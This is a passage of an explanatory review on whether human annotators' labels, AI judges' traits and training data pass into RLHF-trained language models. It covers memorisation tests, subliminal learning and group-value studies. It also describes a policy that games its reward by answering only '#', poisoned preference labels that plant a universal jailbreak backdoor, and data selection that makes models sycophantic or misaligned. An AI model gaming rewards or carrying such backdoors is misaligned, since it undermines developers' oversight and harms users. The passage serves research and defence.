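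These labels stand in for annotators' choices, but no person judged the code. The reward model, a T5 model with 220 million parameters, learned from individual examples labelled good or bad instead of preference pairs. The policy was Gemini Nano-1, with 1.8 billion parameters.

To test for memorisation, the team gave the policy a prompt and measured the edit distance between its output and the target, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer text and counted anything up to 0.1 as a match, so a line of 50 characters could have five wrong and still match. They also compared the target with every stretch of the output that was as long as the target, so that extra comments before or after a copied line wouldn't hide it.

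A capable model can write the correct line of code without having seen it, for example by closing an open bracket. Pappu and colleagues therefore counted an example as memorised only if a control model, trained on other code but none of these programs, failed to produce the target. They also excluded targets that were shorter than ten tokens or resembled something in the prompt.

This is a simplified form of counterfactual memorisation. A strict test would train a new control model for each example, leaving out only that example, whereas this control model had seen none of the programs. A model trained on thousands of programs that use the same invented library could learn the library's conventions and guess a line correctly, and that would count as memorisation. The rates for models trained directly on the programs may therefore be too high.

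### Three ways of using the same examples

Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned one policy directly on the programs. They also trained a reward model on the programs and used it to train a second policy, starting from a reference model that had not been trained on the programs. The second policy's training used the programs' prompts but not their targets. Finally, they trained two Gemma models on the programs with IPO, a form of direct preference training.

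| Training method | Random lines memorised | Planted paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model had learned from the examples. It scored the file-path programs labelled good well above those labelled bad, while a reward model trained without the examples scored the two groups almost the same. The policy also trained on the same prompts whose targets the reward model had seen, which should have made copying easier.

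On the random lines, IPO resembled fine-tuning, as expected of a method that trains the policy directly on the text. Its results on the planted paths were close to those of the reward-model route, so the evidence that direct preference training copies more than that route comes from the random lines. The IPO runs also used a different family of models and a different control.

The fine-tuning figure varies too. A second model fine-tuned on the same programs memorised only 319 of the random lines, about 9 per cent, which is still ten times the rate for the policy trained through a reward model.

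The team repeated the reward-model experiment at a larger scale, with Gemini Nano-1 as the reward model and Gemini Pro as the policy. They used the random lines, the public code dataset CodeXGLUE and Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, and found that the policy copied few examples from any of them. Only the Anthropic run used human preference labels, and its policy was trained on prompts from another dataset, LIMA, which would have made copying from the comparisons unlikely in any case.

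Later researchers seem to have cited this result more often than they have repeated it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, relies on it for the RLHF stage. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) also cites earlier work for that stage and runs its own tests with DPO. The closest experiments on newer models use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, so they involve no annotators and no reward model trained on annotators' labels.

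### Why the paths did not get through

Like the answers in verse described earlier, a planted path can earn a reward only if the policy writes it. Identifying one of 100 paths takes 6.6 bits, which a reward model's scores could easily convey. But if a path is 15 tokens long and the policy has a one-in-ten chance of getting each token right, it would write the whole path once in 10^15 attempts on average.

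Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied text that the policy does write. They used GRPO to train six open models on factual questions, rewarding correct final answers. The models often invented false statements in their reasoning, and when the final answer was correct, the reward applied to the reasoning too. In later multiple-choice tests, the models chose these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often than before the reward, compared with a rise of 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set.

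The models retained false statements about as strongly when they had immediately retracted them as when they had not. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the effect by only about half a point on the one dataset where the team tried it.

A reward can therefore reinforce wording that nobody judged, provided the policy has already produced it. If reward models trained on human labels work the same way, an annotator's favourite phrase could become more common in the policy's output if the policy already uses it occasionally. The policy would almost certainly not pick up a phrase that only the annotator knows.

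### The policy that wrote only "#"

When Pappu and colleagues lowered the KL penalty's coefficient to 0.005, the policy learned to answer every prompt with the single character "#". A weaker penalty might have been expected to bring out more of what the reward model had memorised instead.

In Python, "#" starts a comment, a note that the computer ignores. Comments made up 40 to 50 per cent of the lines in the programs with random targets, and all of those targets were labelled good. According to the team, the reward model had learned to associate comments with a high score, and the policy found the easiest way to write one.

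In the ideal policy with a coefficient of 0.005, a score gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e^20, or about 485 million. At that setting, even a slight general preference for comments could outweigh everything else the reward model had learned.

To remove this preference, the team trained another reward model on the file-path programs alone, so that only the planted paths had good labels. They then trained a policy against it for about 177 passes through the data, with the same weak penalty, and still found no clear case of memorisation.

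A feature that many labels share can thus dominate a policy's output even when the details of individual examples are lost. A policy that writes only "#" had fully learned an accidental preference in its training labels, but a search for copied lines would not detect it. A preference for bullet points could spread in the same way if it affected enough labels.

The strength of the penalty may not fully explain the collapse. In the paper's benchmark results, a policy trained against the same reward model with a penalty coefficient ten times smaller (0.0005) filled in single lines of code about as well as the reference model.

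Reward models can also rely more on simple features when their labels become less informative. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons after the preferred and rejected answers were swapped in a random share of pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with no labels swapped and 0.39 with half of them swapped, at which point the labels carry no information about anyone's preferences. A policy trained against the second reward model would probably learn to write longer answers, even though the labels no longer favoured them.

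### What survives from earlier training

Annotators who write demonstrations can get their words into the policy more directly. Pappu and colleagues took the model that had memorised 319 random lines in fine-tuning and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had not seen those programs. Between 43 and 47 per cent of the lines remained memorised, depending on the KL penalty. Pappu and colleagues call this a majority in the paper's summary, but it is slightly under half.

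The penalty mattered much more for the planted paths. After fine-tuning, the model reproduced them in 54.8 per cent of cases. Reinforcement learning left that rate unchanged with a penalty coefficient of 0.5, but reduced it to 46.8 per cent with 0.1 and to 12.6 per cent with 0.005. A strong penalty therefore preserves what the reference model has memorised.

Reinforcement learning can also make it easier to retrieve data that a model memorised earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three models to answer obscure factual questions that involved no email addresses. They tested the models before and after this training on 200 real email addresses of employees at Enron, a US energy company whose emails are public. They excluded addresses that a model could work out from the person's name by an obvious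 rule.

Given ten attempts per question, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the correct address for 15.5 per cent of people before this training and 37 per cent after it. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.5 to 5 per cent. No model produced any of the invented addresses that the team used as a check, so the models were not just guessing more freely. The second figure for each model comes from the point in training where it did best, which makes the increase look as large as possible. The training used no KL penalty. The addresses probably came from pretraining rather than from annotators.

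Together, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken or strengthen the model's memory of an annotator's demonstrations. Which of these happens seems to depend on the penalty and on what the new reward encourages.

The policy can also memorise the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues split long prompts into two 50-token parts and checked whether the trained policy, given the first part, would produce the second. It did so for fewer than 0.5 per cent of prompts, even after 70 passes with a weak KL penalty. In a shorter run, a tenfold higher learning rate nearly doubled the memorisation rate. With Gemini Pro, the rate stayed below 1 per cent on every dataset they tried.

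A different test did recover some prompts. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on questions with known answers. They gave the model only the standard opening of a conversation, with no question in it, and it generated questions. Some of the 100,000 outputs matched training questions word for word.

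Barbero and colleagues also compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions became more likely, and some rose from about 10^−11 to 10^−5. Part of this could reflect familiarity with the general style of the questions. They could not explain the increase, since PPO rewards answers and does not train the policy to predict prompts. One possible explanation is that the answers often restate the question.

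If a developer reuses prompts that annotators typed, as Anthropic did, the policy could in principle repeat the annotators' wording even if it repeated none of their choices.

### What a search for copied text misses

Edit distance can miss a copy that a reader would recognise at once. Barbero and colleagues describe an output that repeated a maths question from the training data, with the same problem and correct answer but different wrong options. By a measure based on edit distance, the two texts were 70 per cent similar, well below the usual threshold of 90 per cent. The team also compared texts with an embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning. They estimate that character matching would have missed at least nine tenths of the supervised fine-tuning data they could extract.

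Two pieces of code can also do the same thing but be written differently. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent ran functions from the training data and the models' versions of them on the same inputs and compared the results. A function counted as memorised if the model's version behaved the same way in at least 80 per cent of cases, had different text, and had no equivalent in the output of a model without the same exposure to the data.

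Between 0.3 and 3.4 per cent of functions met this test. Comparing the text alone would have missed more than 90 per cent of the functions that the agent flagged. The data came from the later stages of pretraining, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in RLHF. But it means that Pappu and colleagues' 0.9 per cent can't be read as the share of everything the policy learned from those examples.

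Even these broader tests detect only content from particular examples, so they can miss an annotator's general preferences. If an annotator always prefers the shorter of two answers, the policy could become briefer on every subject without repeating a sentence from that person's data, and it would score zero on all of these tests. Detecting the change would require comparing policies trained with and without that annotator's labels.

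### How many labels it takes to change a policy

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels are another way to measure how much a reward model can pass from annotators to the policy. Researchers can check whether the policy's behaviour has changed, so they don't need to find copied text.

Scattered errors mostly weaken the reward model's preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping about 16 per cent of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a reward model with 86 million parameters. In one with 2 billion, it took about 33 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model gives a similar figure. If labels match the shared preference 75 per cent of the time, the best-fitting gap is log 3 = 1.10. Swapping 23 per cent of the labels lowers the match to about 63 per cent and halves the gap to 0.55.

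Errors in the same direction have an effect at much lower rates. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) altered part of Anthropic's harmlessness data so that the labels favoured the harmful answer on prompts with one recognisable feature. They then trained separate reward models and used PPO to train policies against them.

Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5 per cent of the data, reduced how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher on prompts with that feature, from 73 to about 43 per cent of pairs. On ordinary prompts the figure stayed at about 74 per cent, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

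The policy's behaviour changed only when altered labels made up around 5 per cent of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons, about ten times as many as it took to change the reward model. At 4 per cent, the reward model already preferred the harmful answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs, but the policy still answered safely. A reward model can therefore have a well-established preference that does not show in the policy's answers.

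Altering 3 per cent of the labels was enough to change the policy if it was trained twice on the reinforcement learning data, or if all the altered labels concerned a single topic, although in that case the effect was mostly limited to that topic. The threshold was about the same for policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr suggest that more altered labels make the reward model more confident and give the policy more training on the prompts concerned.

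That practice was possible because the experiment reused the reward model's prompts in reinforcement learning. The supervised fine-tuning data also contained the altered examples, so the reward model was not the policy's only source. Rando and Tramèr report that the effect also appears when the fine-tuning data is clean, and that supervised fine-tuning alone did not make the behaviour generalise to new prompts.

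One prolific annotator could supply close to 5 per cent of the comparisons, since Anthropic's 20 busiest early workers averaged about 4 per cent each. But an ordinary annotator's taste would affect only some of their labels, and it would rarely be tied to such a clear feature of the prompt. The 5 per cent figure therefore suggests that the policy is less sensitive than the reward model, but it is less useful as a threshold for ordinary tastes.

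Direct preference training seems to be more sensitive. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that altering 0.5 per cent of the data could change a policy trained with DPO, if the altered examples were carefully chosen and the change was tied to a feature of the prompt. A change that applied to all prompts required altering about 25 per cent of the data, even with careful selection. An annotator's general taste is closer to the second case, although it doesn't have to reverse what everyone else prefers.

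In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what a single user could change by typing prompts and rating the answers. They simulated such a user by mixing one person's ratings with ordinary feedback to train Zephyr-7B, an open model. With 200 of these ratings in a dataset of 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal in up to 65 per cent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5 per cent before. In a test with false financial news, 100 ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still had a clear effect.

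Most of the effect disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. It kept its original answers about the imaginary animal and the financial news until the team used 5,000 of the user's ratings in a dataset of 10,000, and even then it gave the false answer only 16 per cent of the time. An insecure way of writing code spread more easily, appearing in 60 per cent of the model's solutions after 200 ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behaviour the model already shows than to overwrite what it has learned.

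They trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which adjusts the policy directly from positive and negative ratings. A check with DPO produced a smaller effect, of 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers. Neither method uses a separate reward model, so the result is evidence that one person's feedback can matter in direct preference training, but it doesn't show how much of that feedback would pass through a reward model's scores.

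## Can a judge's unrelated traits reach the policy through scores alone?

A judge's trait can slightly shift a policy's preferences even when the policy writes only lists of numbers and learns only from the judge's scores for them. Kim and Choi (2026) showed this in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* for two small models, each scored by a judge that shared its base model. They detected no transfer when the judge had a different base model, so it is doubtful that human annotators could pass on traits this way.

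In the experiments described so far, the labels were about the behaviour that changed. For example, ratings of false statements about an imaginary animal changed what the model said about that animal. The question here is whether a judge that favours sloths could make a policy favour sloths by scoring text unrelated to animals.

### Traits hidden in number lists

The idea comes from work on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which one model picked up another's trait from data that never mentioned it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One model, the teacher, is given a system prompt saying that it loves cats. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything else. A second model, the student, learns to imitate the lists through supervised fine-tuning, without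 seeing the prompt. When researchers ask for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

The effect is usually stronger when teacher and student have the same base model. Imitating the teacher's numbers changes weights that also affect what the student writes about animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single vector added to the model's internal activations. Lecture notes from MIT describe it as strengthening tendencies the student already had, rather than giving it new information.

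Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA to train a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When they trained and tested the student with Qwen's default system prompt, it named wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 9 per cent before training. When they left that prompt out of the test, the same student named wolves in only 13 per cent. The effect weakened when the LoRA adapter was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found similar transfer in models that process images, but its strength varied with the animal and the model.

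### Labels on lists of numbers

In those experiments, the teacher wrote the text that the student imitated. Magistrali and colleagues instead had the policy write the lists itself, so that only a judge's labels could carry the trait. The policy and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B.

For each prompt, the policy wrote five lists. The judge then calculated how probable each list was, once with a system prompt saying that it loved cats and once with a neutral prompt. The score was the difference:

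score = log p(list, given the cat prompt) − log p(list, given the neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring list the rejected one. The team trained the policy on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO, so there was no reward model. They also trained a second policy with the labels swapped, and a control policy on labels from a neutral judge. They then asked each policy to choose its favourite of five animals, using 50 versions of the question, and compared the probabilities of the answers.

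| Judge's animal | Normal labels vs control | Swapped labels vs control | Normal vs swapped | Questions on which normal beat swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

The labels clearly changed the policy's preference for cats and lions, but the result for pandas was close to chance. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred lists alone had a much smaller effect, between 1.2 and 2.3 points. A second round of training strengthened the effect of supervised fine-tuning but weakened the effect of DPO for all three animals.

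Three animals are too few to show how general the effect is, and the team chose them because the judge already had a measurable preference for them. The margins of error reflect variation between the 50 questions, not between repeated training runs, so another run with the same labels might give a different result.

A more serious limitation is that Magistrali and colleagues chose their labels by subtracting the neutral score from the judge's score. This removes the part of the score that has nothing to do with the judge's favourite animal, which is most of it. In Kim and Choi's experiments, that part made up between 96 and 99.6 per cent of the judges' effect. Magistrali and colleagues' labels therefore contained a much purer signal of the trait than an ordinary judge would give.

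The result did not hold for a more ordinary judge, which read two lists and picked one. When only a system prompt gave the judge its trait, the policy trained on normal labels beat the one trained on swapped labels on 0 per cent of the questions for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas. Successful transfer would have put these figures well above 50 per cent. A judge whose weights had been changed to favour the animal did better for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

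### Full scores in ordinary reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi tested whether a trait could reach the policy without this subtraction. They trained two policies, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, using GRPO with groups of eight answers. A full run had 80 steps of 256 answers each.

The policy wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 3.14. Any list that broke the rules, for example by naming one of the animals, received the lowest score in its group. The judge was the policy's own base model, given a preference for an animal by a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list, whereas judges are usually asked to rate quality. It was not a reward model trained on human labels.

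Training changes a policy's preferences for many reasons besides the judge's favourite animal. To separate these, Kim and Choi ran the training in pairs. Both runs in a pair started with the same weights and prompts, but their judges favoured different animals. The outcome for a sloth judge and a lemur judge was

B = average of [log p("sloth") − log p("lemur")] over 40 test items

S = ½ × (change in B with the sloth judge − change in B with the lemur judge)

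A positive S means that the policies' preferences differed in the same direction as their judges' preferences, even if one of the policies did not come to prefer its judge's animal. In one set of Llama runs with number lists, B fell by 0.59 with the sloth judge and by 0.77 with the lemur judge. Both policies moved towards lemurs, but the one with the sloth judge moved less, so S was 0.09.

Kim and Choi combined two policies, two ways of giving the judge its trait, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 conditions. They excluded two because the untrained Qwen policy followed the rules too rarely, and did between 8 and 28 pairs of runs in each of the other 46.

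They detected transfer in 17 conditions at a false-discovery rate of 5 per cent, which means that on average at most about one in twenty such detections should be false. An eighteenth condition just missed that level but met the paper's looser criterion. All 18 effects were in the judges' direction, and six came from number lists, which cannot contain any letters of an animal's name. Ten remain under a more cautious correction that allows for any kind of dependence between conditions.

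In one of the 18 conditions, the policy wrote words such as "squishy" and "goo" early in training, and the slug judge favoured them. The results from the other 17 conditions still hold.

The effects were small. S averaged about 0.035, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed by a factor of about 1.07 between paired runs. If one policy gave both names equal probability, the other would favour its judge's animal by about 51.7 to 48.3.

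### From a judge's trait to a policy's answer

Kim and Choi divide the route from the judge to the policy's answers into four stages (emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour), and a trait can be lost at any of them.

Emission means that the judge's trait affects its scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 conditions. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. On number lists, an animal's name in the system prompt made the judge favour larger or smaller numbers, and the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size.

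Much of this came from the animal's name in the prompt rather than from a preference for the animal. Changing the system prompt from "You love" to "You hate" preserved most of the bias towards larger or smaller numbers. When Kim and Choi named both animals in every prompt and changed only which one the judge liked, emission fell to a fifth or less of its former level. Some of the apparent transfer of preference to the policy may therefore be an effect of mentioning an animal.

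Absorption depends on whether the lists favoured by the judge are ones that change the policy's preference. To a first approximation, one training step changes B by

change in B ≈ η × sum of (A × k)

Here η is the learning rate, and A is a list's score relative to its group, in standard deviations. The last term, k, is how much B rises when training makes that list more likely. It can be nonzero even for a list of numbers, because the weights that produce numbers also affect the probabilities of animal names.

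At the first step, both runs in a pair have the same policy and therefore the same k for every list. Write d for half the difference between the two judges' values of A. The difference between the runs is then

change in S ≈ η × sum of (d × k)

Since d averages zero within each group, this sum is proportional to the covariance of d and k. The parts of the score that both judges share largely cancel, so a trait can have an effect even when it accounts for only a few per cent of the score.

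Suppose the sloth judge favours one list more than the lemur judge does (d = 0.1) and another list less (d = −0.1). If k is 3 for the first list and 1 for the second, the sum is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the policies move in their judges' directions. If k is 1 for the first list and 3 for the second, the sum is −0.2, and the policies move in the opposite directions. If k is the same for both lists, the sum is 0 and the trait has no effect, however strongly it shows in the scores.

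Absorption is the correlation between d and k. In the 35 conditions where Kim and Choi could average it over eight versions of each judge, its correlation with S was 0.49. Results could depend heavily on the version of the judge. In one set of conditions, they fine-tuned several judges, changing only the random seed. With one seed, the elephant and tiger judges moved the Llama policy in their own directions (S = 0.09), and with another they moved it about as far in the opposite directions. In a different set of conditions, almost all the seeds moved the policy in the judges' direction.

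The third stage, transfer, is the accumulation of these small changes over 80 steps. The formula describes only the start of training, because k changes as the policy does. To check that the difference between the judges was responsible, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained on

reward = average of the two scores + α × half the difference between them

When α is 1, this is the ordinary reward. When α is 0, both runs receive the same reward. In the two conditions tested, setting α to 0 reduced S from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, while the policies moved about as far from the reference model as before. The result rules out the judges' shared preferences as the cause, although runs with identical rewards would not be expected to differ consistently anyway. Doubling the difference (α = 2) did not reliably increase the effect.

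Replacing the eight scores in each group with fixed ranks did not stop the trait from reaching the policy, so the order of the answers was enough to transmit it. A KL penalty offers little protection because the policy changes so little. In the Qwen conditions with number lists and system-prompt judges, the final KL divergence was only about 0.09.

The evidence is weakest for the last stage, behaviour. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve conditions, and in two of them the policy's choice of animal moved in the judge's direction by less than one percentage point. With twelve tests, those two results could be due to chance. One of the two conditions was also not among the 18 in which they had detected transfer.

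A change in B can leave the policy's answers unchanged because it affects only some forms of a word. In the warbler and slug runs with the Llama policy and number lists, the shift affected the capitalised singular, which is the form the policy normally uses to begin a direct answer. The sloth and lemur runs had about twice the transfer, but the shift did not affect that form and the policy's choices stayed the same.

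### Judges with a different base model

Kim and Choi tested whether judge and policy need to share a base model for traits to transfer by having the Qwen model judge the Llama policy and the Llama model judge the Qwen policy. The judges' traits still showed in their scores in 45 of 46 conditions, but none of the 46 met the criterion for transfer. The average S was 0.002 (95 per cent interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for judges that shared the policy's base model.

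A judge's favourite animal affected its scores, but the policy did not absorb the trait from them. When two judges with the same favourite animal but different base models scored the same lists, the trait raised the scores of different lists for each judge. Each judge gave higher scores to lists that were connected to the animal in its own weights, and those connections were mostly different in the policy.

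Kim and Choi also tested 8-billion-parameter judges from the Llama and Qwen families in eight conditions where the original judges had transferred their traits. They detected no transfer in any of the 16 combinations, even when the judge came from the policy's own model family.

A cue that all the models share can still reach the policy to some extent. Every judge favoured invented words with letters from its animal's name, and in the Qwen conditions that used such words, absorption predicted the small remaining effects well (correlation 0.84). On number lists, where the judges shared no such cue, the correlation was weak.

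### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment with traits that a developer would want to avoid. They used system prompts to tell one judge in each pair that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. They completed 40 pairs of runs in each of twelve conditions.

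Six conditions showed transfer at the end of training. The policies had moved in their judges' directions in four of them and in the opposite directions in the other two. With Qwen and number lists, for example, the policy trained with the rude judge described itself as less rude than the policy trained with the polite judge did. A developer therefore could not assume that a judge's flaw would reappear in the policy in the same form.

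The clearest effect came from the harsh judge with the Qwen policy and invented words. The average shift was 0.95 times the standard deviation across pairs of runs, so it was consistent, but this ratio doesn't measure how large it was. In three conditions, all with Qwen, the judges also changed how often the policy chose each of two descriptions of itself, by at most one percentage point.

Kim and Choi report that undesirable dispositions reached the policy's answers, which were descriptions of its own manner inferred from the probabilities of different replies. They did not test whether the policy was ruder to users.

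They suggest using emission and absorption to check a judge before training. The three conditions with the least absorption showed no transfer, and in the other nine the policies first moved in the direction that absorption predicted. In the animal experiments, however, a classifier based on absorption correctly predicted whether a condition would show transfer only 57 per cent of the time, while always predicting no transfer would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

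### From AI judges to human annotators

Kim and Choi did not study people, so applying their results to annotators is an inference. People share no weights with the policy. If even a larger model from the policy's own family favours the wrong lists, there is little reason to think that a sloth lover would favour whichever of two lists of numbers makes a particular policy like sloths.

A reward model could restore the missing connection if it had the same base model as the policy. If an annotator consistently prefers answers that praise sloths, a reward model that learned this preference might also score unrelated text slightly differently, as Kim and Choi's fine-tuned judges did. Because its weights would be similar to the policy's, those differences might match the policy's connections between sloths and other text.

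InstructGPT's recipe meets this condition, but the 8-billion-parameter results suggest that the policy and reward model would also need to be the same size. A judge's unrelated traits seem unlikely to reach the policy this way in Rufus-Air, whose policy and reward model come from different families.

The closest available evidence comes from the fine-tuned judges, and it is mixed. Kim and Choi trained each judge on 400 items expressing a preference for one animal, and transfer occurred in 8 of 23 conditions. They also trained judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one was preferred, which is more like the preference pairs that annotators label. These judges learned the preference and applied it to new comparisons, but they did not reproduce the transfer in the three conditions tested.

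A reward model trained on human labels also scores with a layer trained to predict people's choices, whereas Kim and Choi's judges scored a list by how probable it was. It learns from many annotators at once, so one person's trait would be a smaller part of what it learned. Changing only a judge's random seed could reverse the effect, so two reward models trained on the same annotator's labels might push a policy in opposite directions.

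Annotators' choices between ordinary answers are a more plausible route, because this route may not require shared weights. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) describes a way to select pairs from an existing preference dataset so that training on them gives a model a particular trait. The method gives a teacher model a system prompt describing the trait, then scores every pair by how much the prompt increases the teacher's preference for the answer already labelled as better. Training then uses the highest-scoring pairs.

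*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to select 25,000 pairs out of 740,000. Models trained on these pairs with DPO became more sycophantic or more misaligned than models trained on a random selection. The paper notes that these effects, unlike ordinary subliminal learning, also appear in models other than the teacher. One likely reason is that different models learn similar associations from human writing, so many weak hints in ordinary text can add up to the same trait in all of them. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* also found that transfer in this setting grew with the size of the LoRA adapter, which suggests that the limits Nief and colleagues found for number lists don't apply in the same way.

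Annotators could introduce similar weak patterns by consistently preferring answers with a certain tone. But selecting the most suggestive 3 per cent of a dataset is a much stronger intervention than labelling whatever pairs arrive. These experiments also used DPO, so they don't show whether the patterns would reach the policy through a reward model.

### A small test with human annotators

One small Stanford study, *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, tested for subliminal transfer from people by training four versions of Qwen2.5 0.5B on choices by PRISM participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each version learned from about 600 preference pairs through DPO, without a reward model. The pairs came only from conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects.

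The researchers then compared each model's answers to international survey questions with the answers people in the four countries had given. All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion. If national opinions had passed through the neutral conversations, each model should have been closest to the country whose participants had trained it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the advantage for a model's own country ranged from −0.033 to +0.022, and none of the four differences was statistically reliable.

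The two models differed slightly in style. The American-trained model used more colons and the British-trained one more question marks. But a classifier distinguished their answers with an average accuracy of only 52.7 per cent, ranging from 46 to 61 per cent across test sets, which was not clearly better than guessing.

This is weak evidence either way. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against work that relies on language models. Another rejected post, *Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback?*, appears to describe the same study and calls it purely preliminary. The model was very small, and PRISM's answers may have been too similar to reveal much about participants' values.

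The study also trained only one model per country. In Kim and Choi's experiments, differences between random seeds accounted for 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in S for a given pair of animals, and they concluded that a single pair of runs gives almost no evidence of whether a trait has passed. A study of annotators would need at least eight pairs of runs to detect effects as small as theirs. It would also need a reward model that shares the policy's base model in some runs and not in others.

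## Do trained policies take on the values and habits of the people who rated them?

Policies trained on different groups' ratings behave slightly differently. But the main experiments on group values used direct preference training or rewards taken from survey answers, so they don't show what a reward model would pass on. The evidence on habits is much stronger for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, than for the popular claim that words such as "delve" come from annotators' regional English. Sycophancy appears in people's labels, in reward models and in trained policies.

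### Opinion polls for language models

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The researchers noted that this roughly matched the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, many of whom were young graduates.

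That match is only a correlation. The tuned models had also learned from demonstrations, and OpenAI's instructions had influenced both the demonstrations and the labels. Any of these could have shaped the models' answers.

A later finding also fits poorly with the idea that each model reflects its own annotators. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, found that 21 leading models varied less in their preferences than people in five countries did. If each developer's annotators had strongly influenced its models, models from different developers should have differed more, unless the developers had all hired similar people.

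### One policy for each group

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, ran a more direct test by changing the raters and keeping the rest of the training the same. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings.

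The raters had no influence on the choice of prompts, which came from existing test sets and all concerned gender. Every group rated answers from the same pool of 1,761. An uncensored open model had written the answers, and it was sometimes told to answer like a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. This gave the raters a wide range of values to choose between.

The groups used the scales differently. The odds of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower for men than for women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27 per cent higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44 per cent higher for Black participants than for White ones.

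The team then used DPO to train separate policies on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. The two groups in each comparison contributed equal numbers of ratings. Ali and colleagues repeated the training with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the policies' answers.

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in ratings | Difference between policies |
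|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men gave lower ratings | Policy trained on women's ratings 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives gave higher ratings | Policy trained on liberals' ratings 4.9 points higher |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants gave higher ratings | Policy trained on White participants' ratings 4.6 points higher |

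Each point is one hundredth of the full scale, and the figures are averages over the seven models. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures (3.4, 5.0 and 4.7). Each effect was limited to the quality the group had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made no clear difference to emotional awareness.

These results show that the choice of raters affected the policies, but not that each policy copied its raters' standards. Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the answers than liberals did, yet the policy trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Leniency alone can't explain this, because DPO learns from which of two answers is rated higher, and a group that rates every answer one point higher produces the same training pairs.

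The more generous groups may have distinguished less sharply between good and bad answers. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal and White raters. The score would then measure agreement with that standard, and a different judge might have reversed the ranking of the policies. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85 per cent of the time on 50 answers, but two people can't represent the range of standards the study found.

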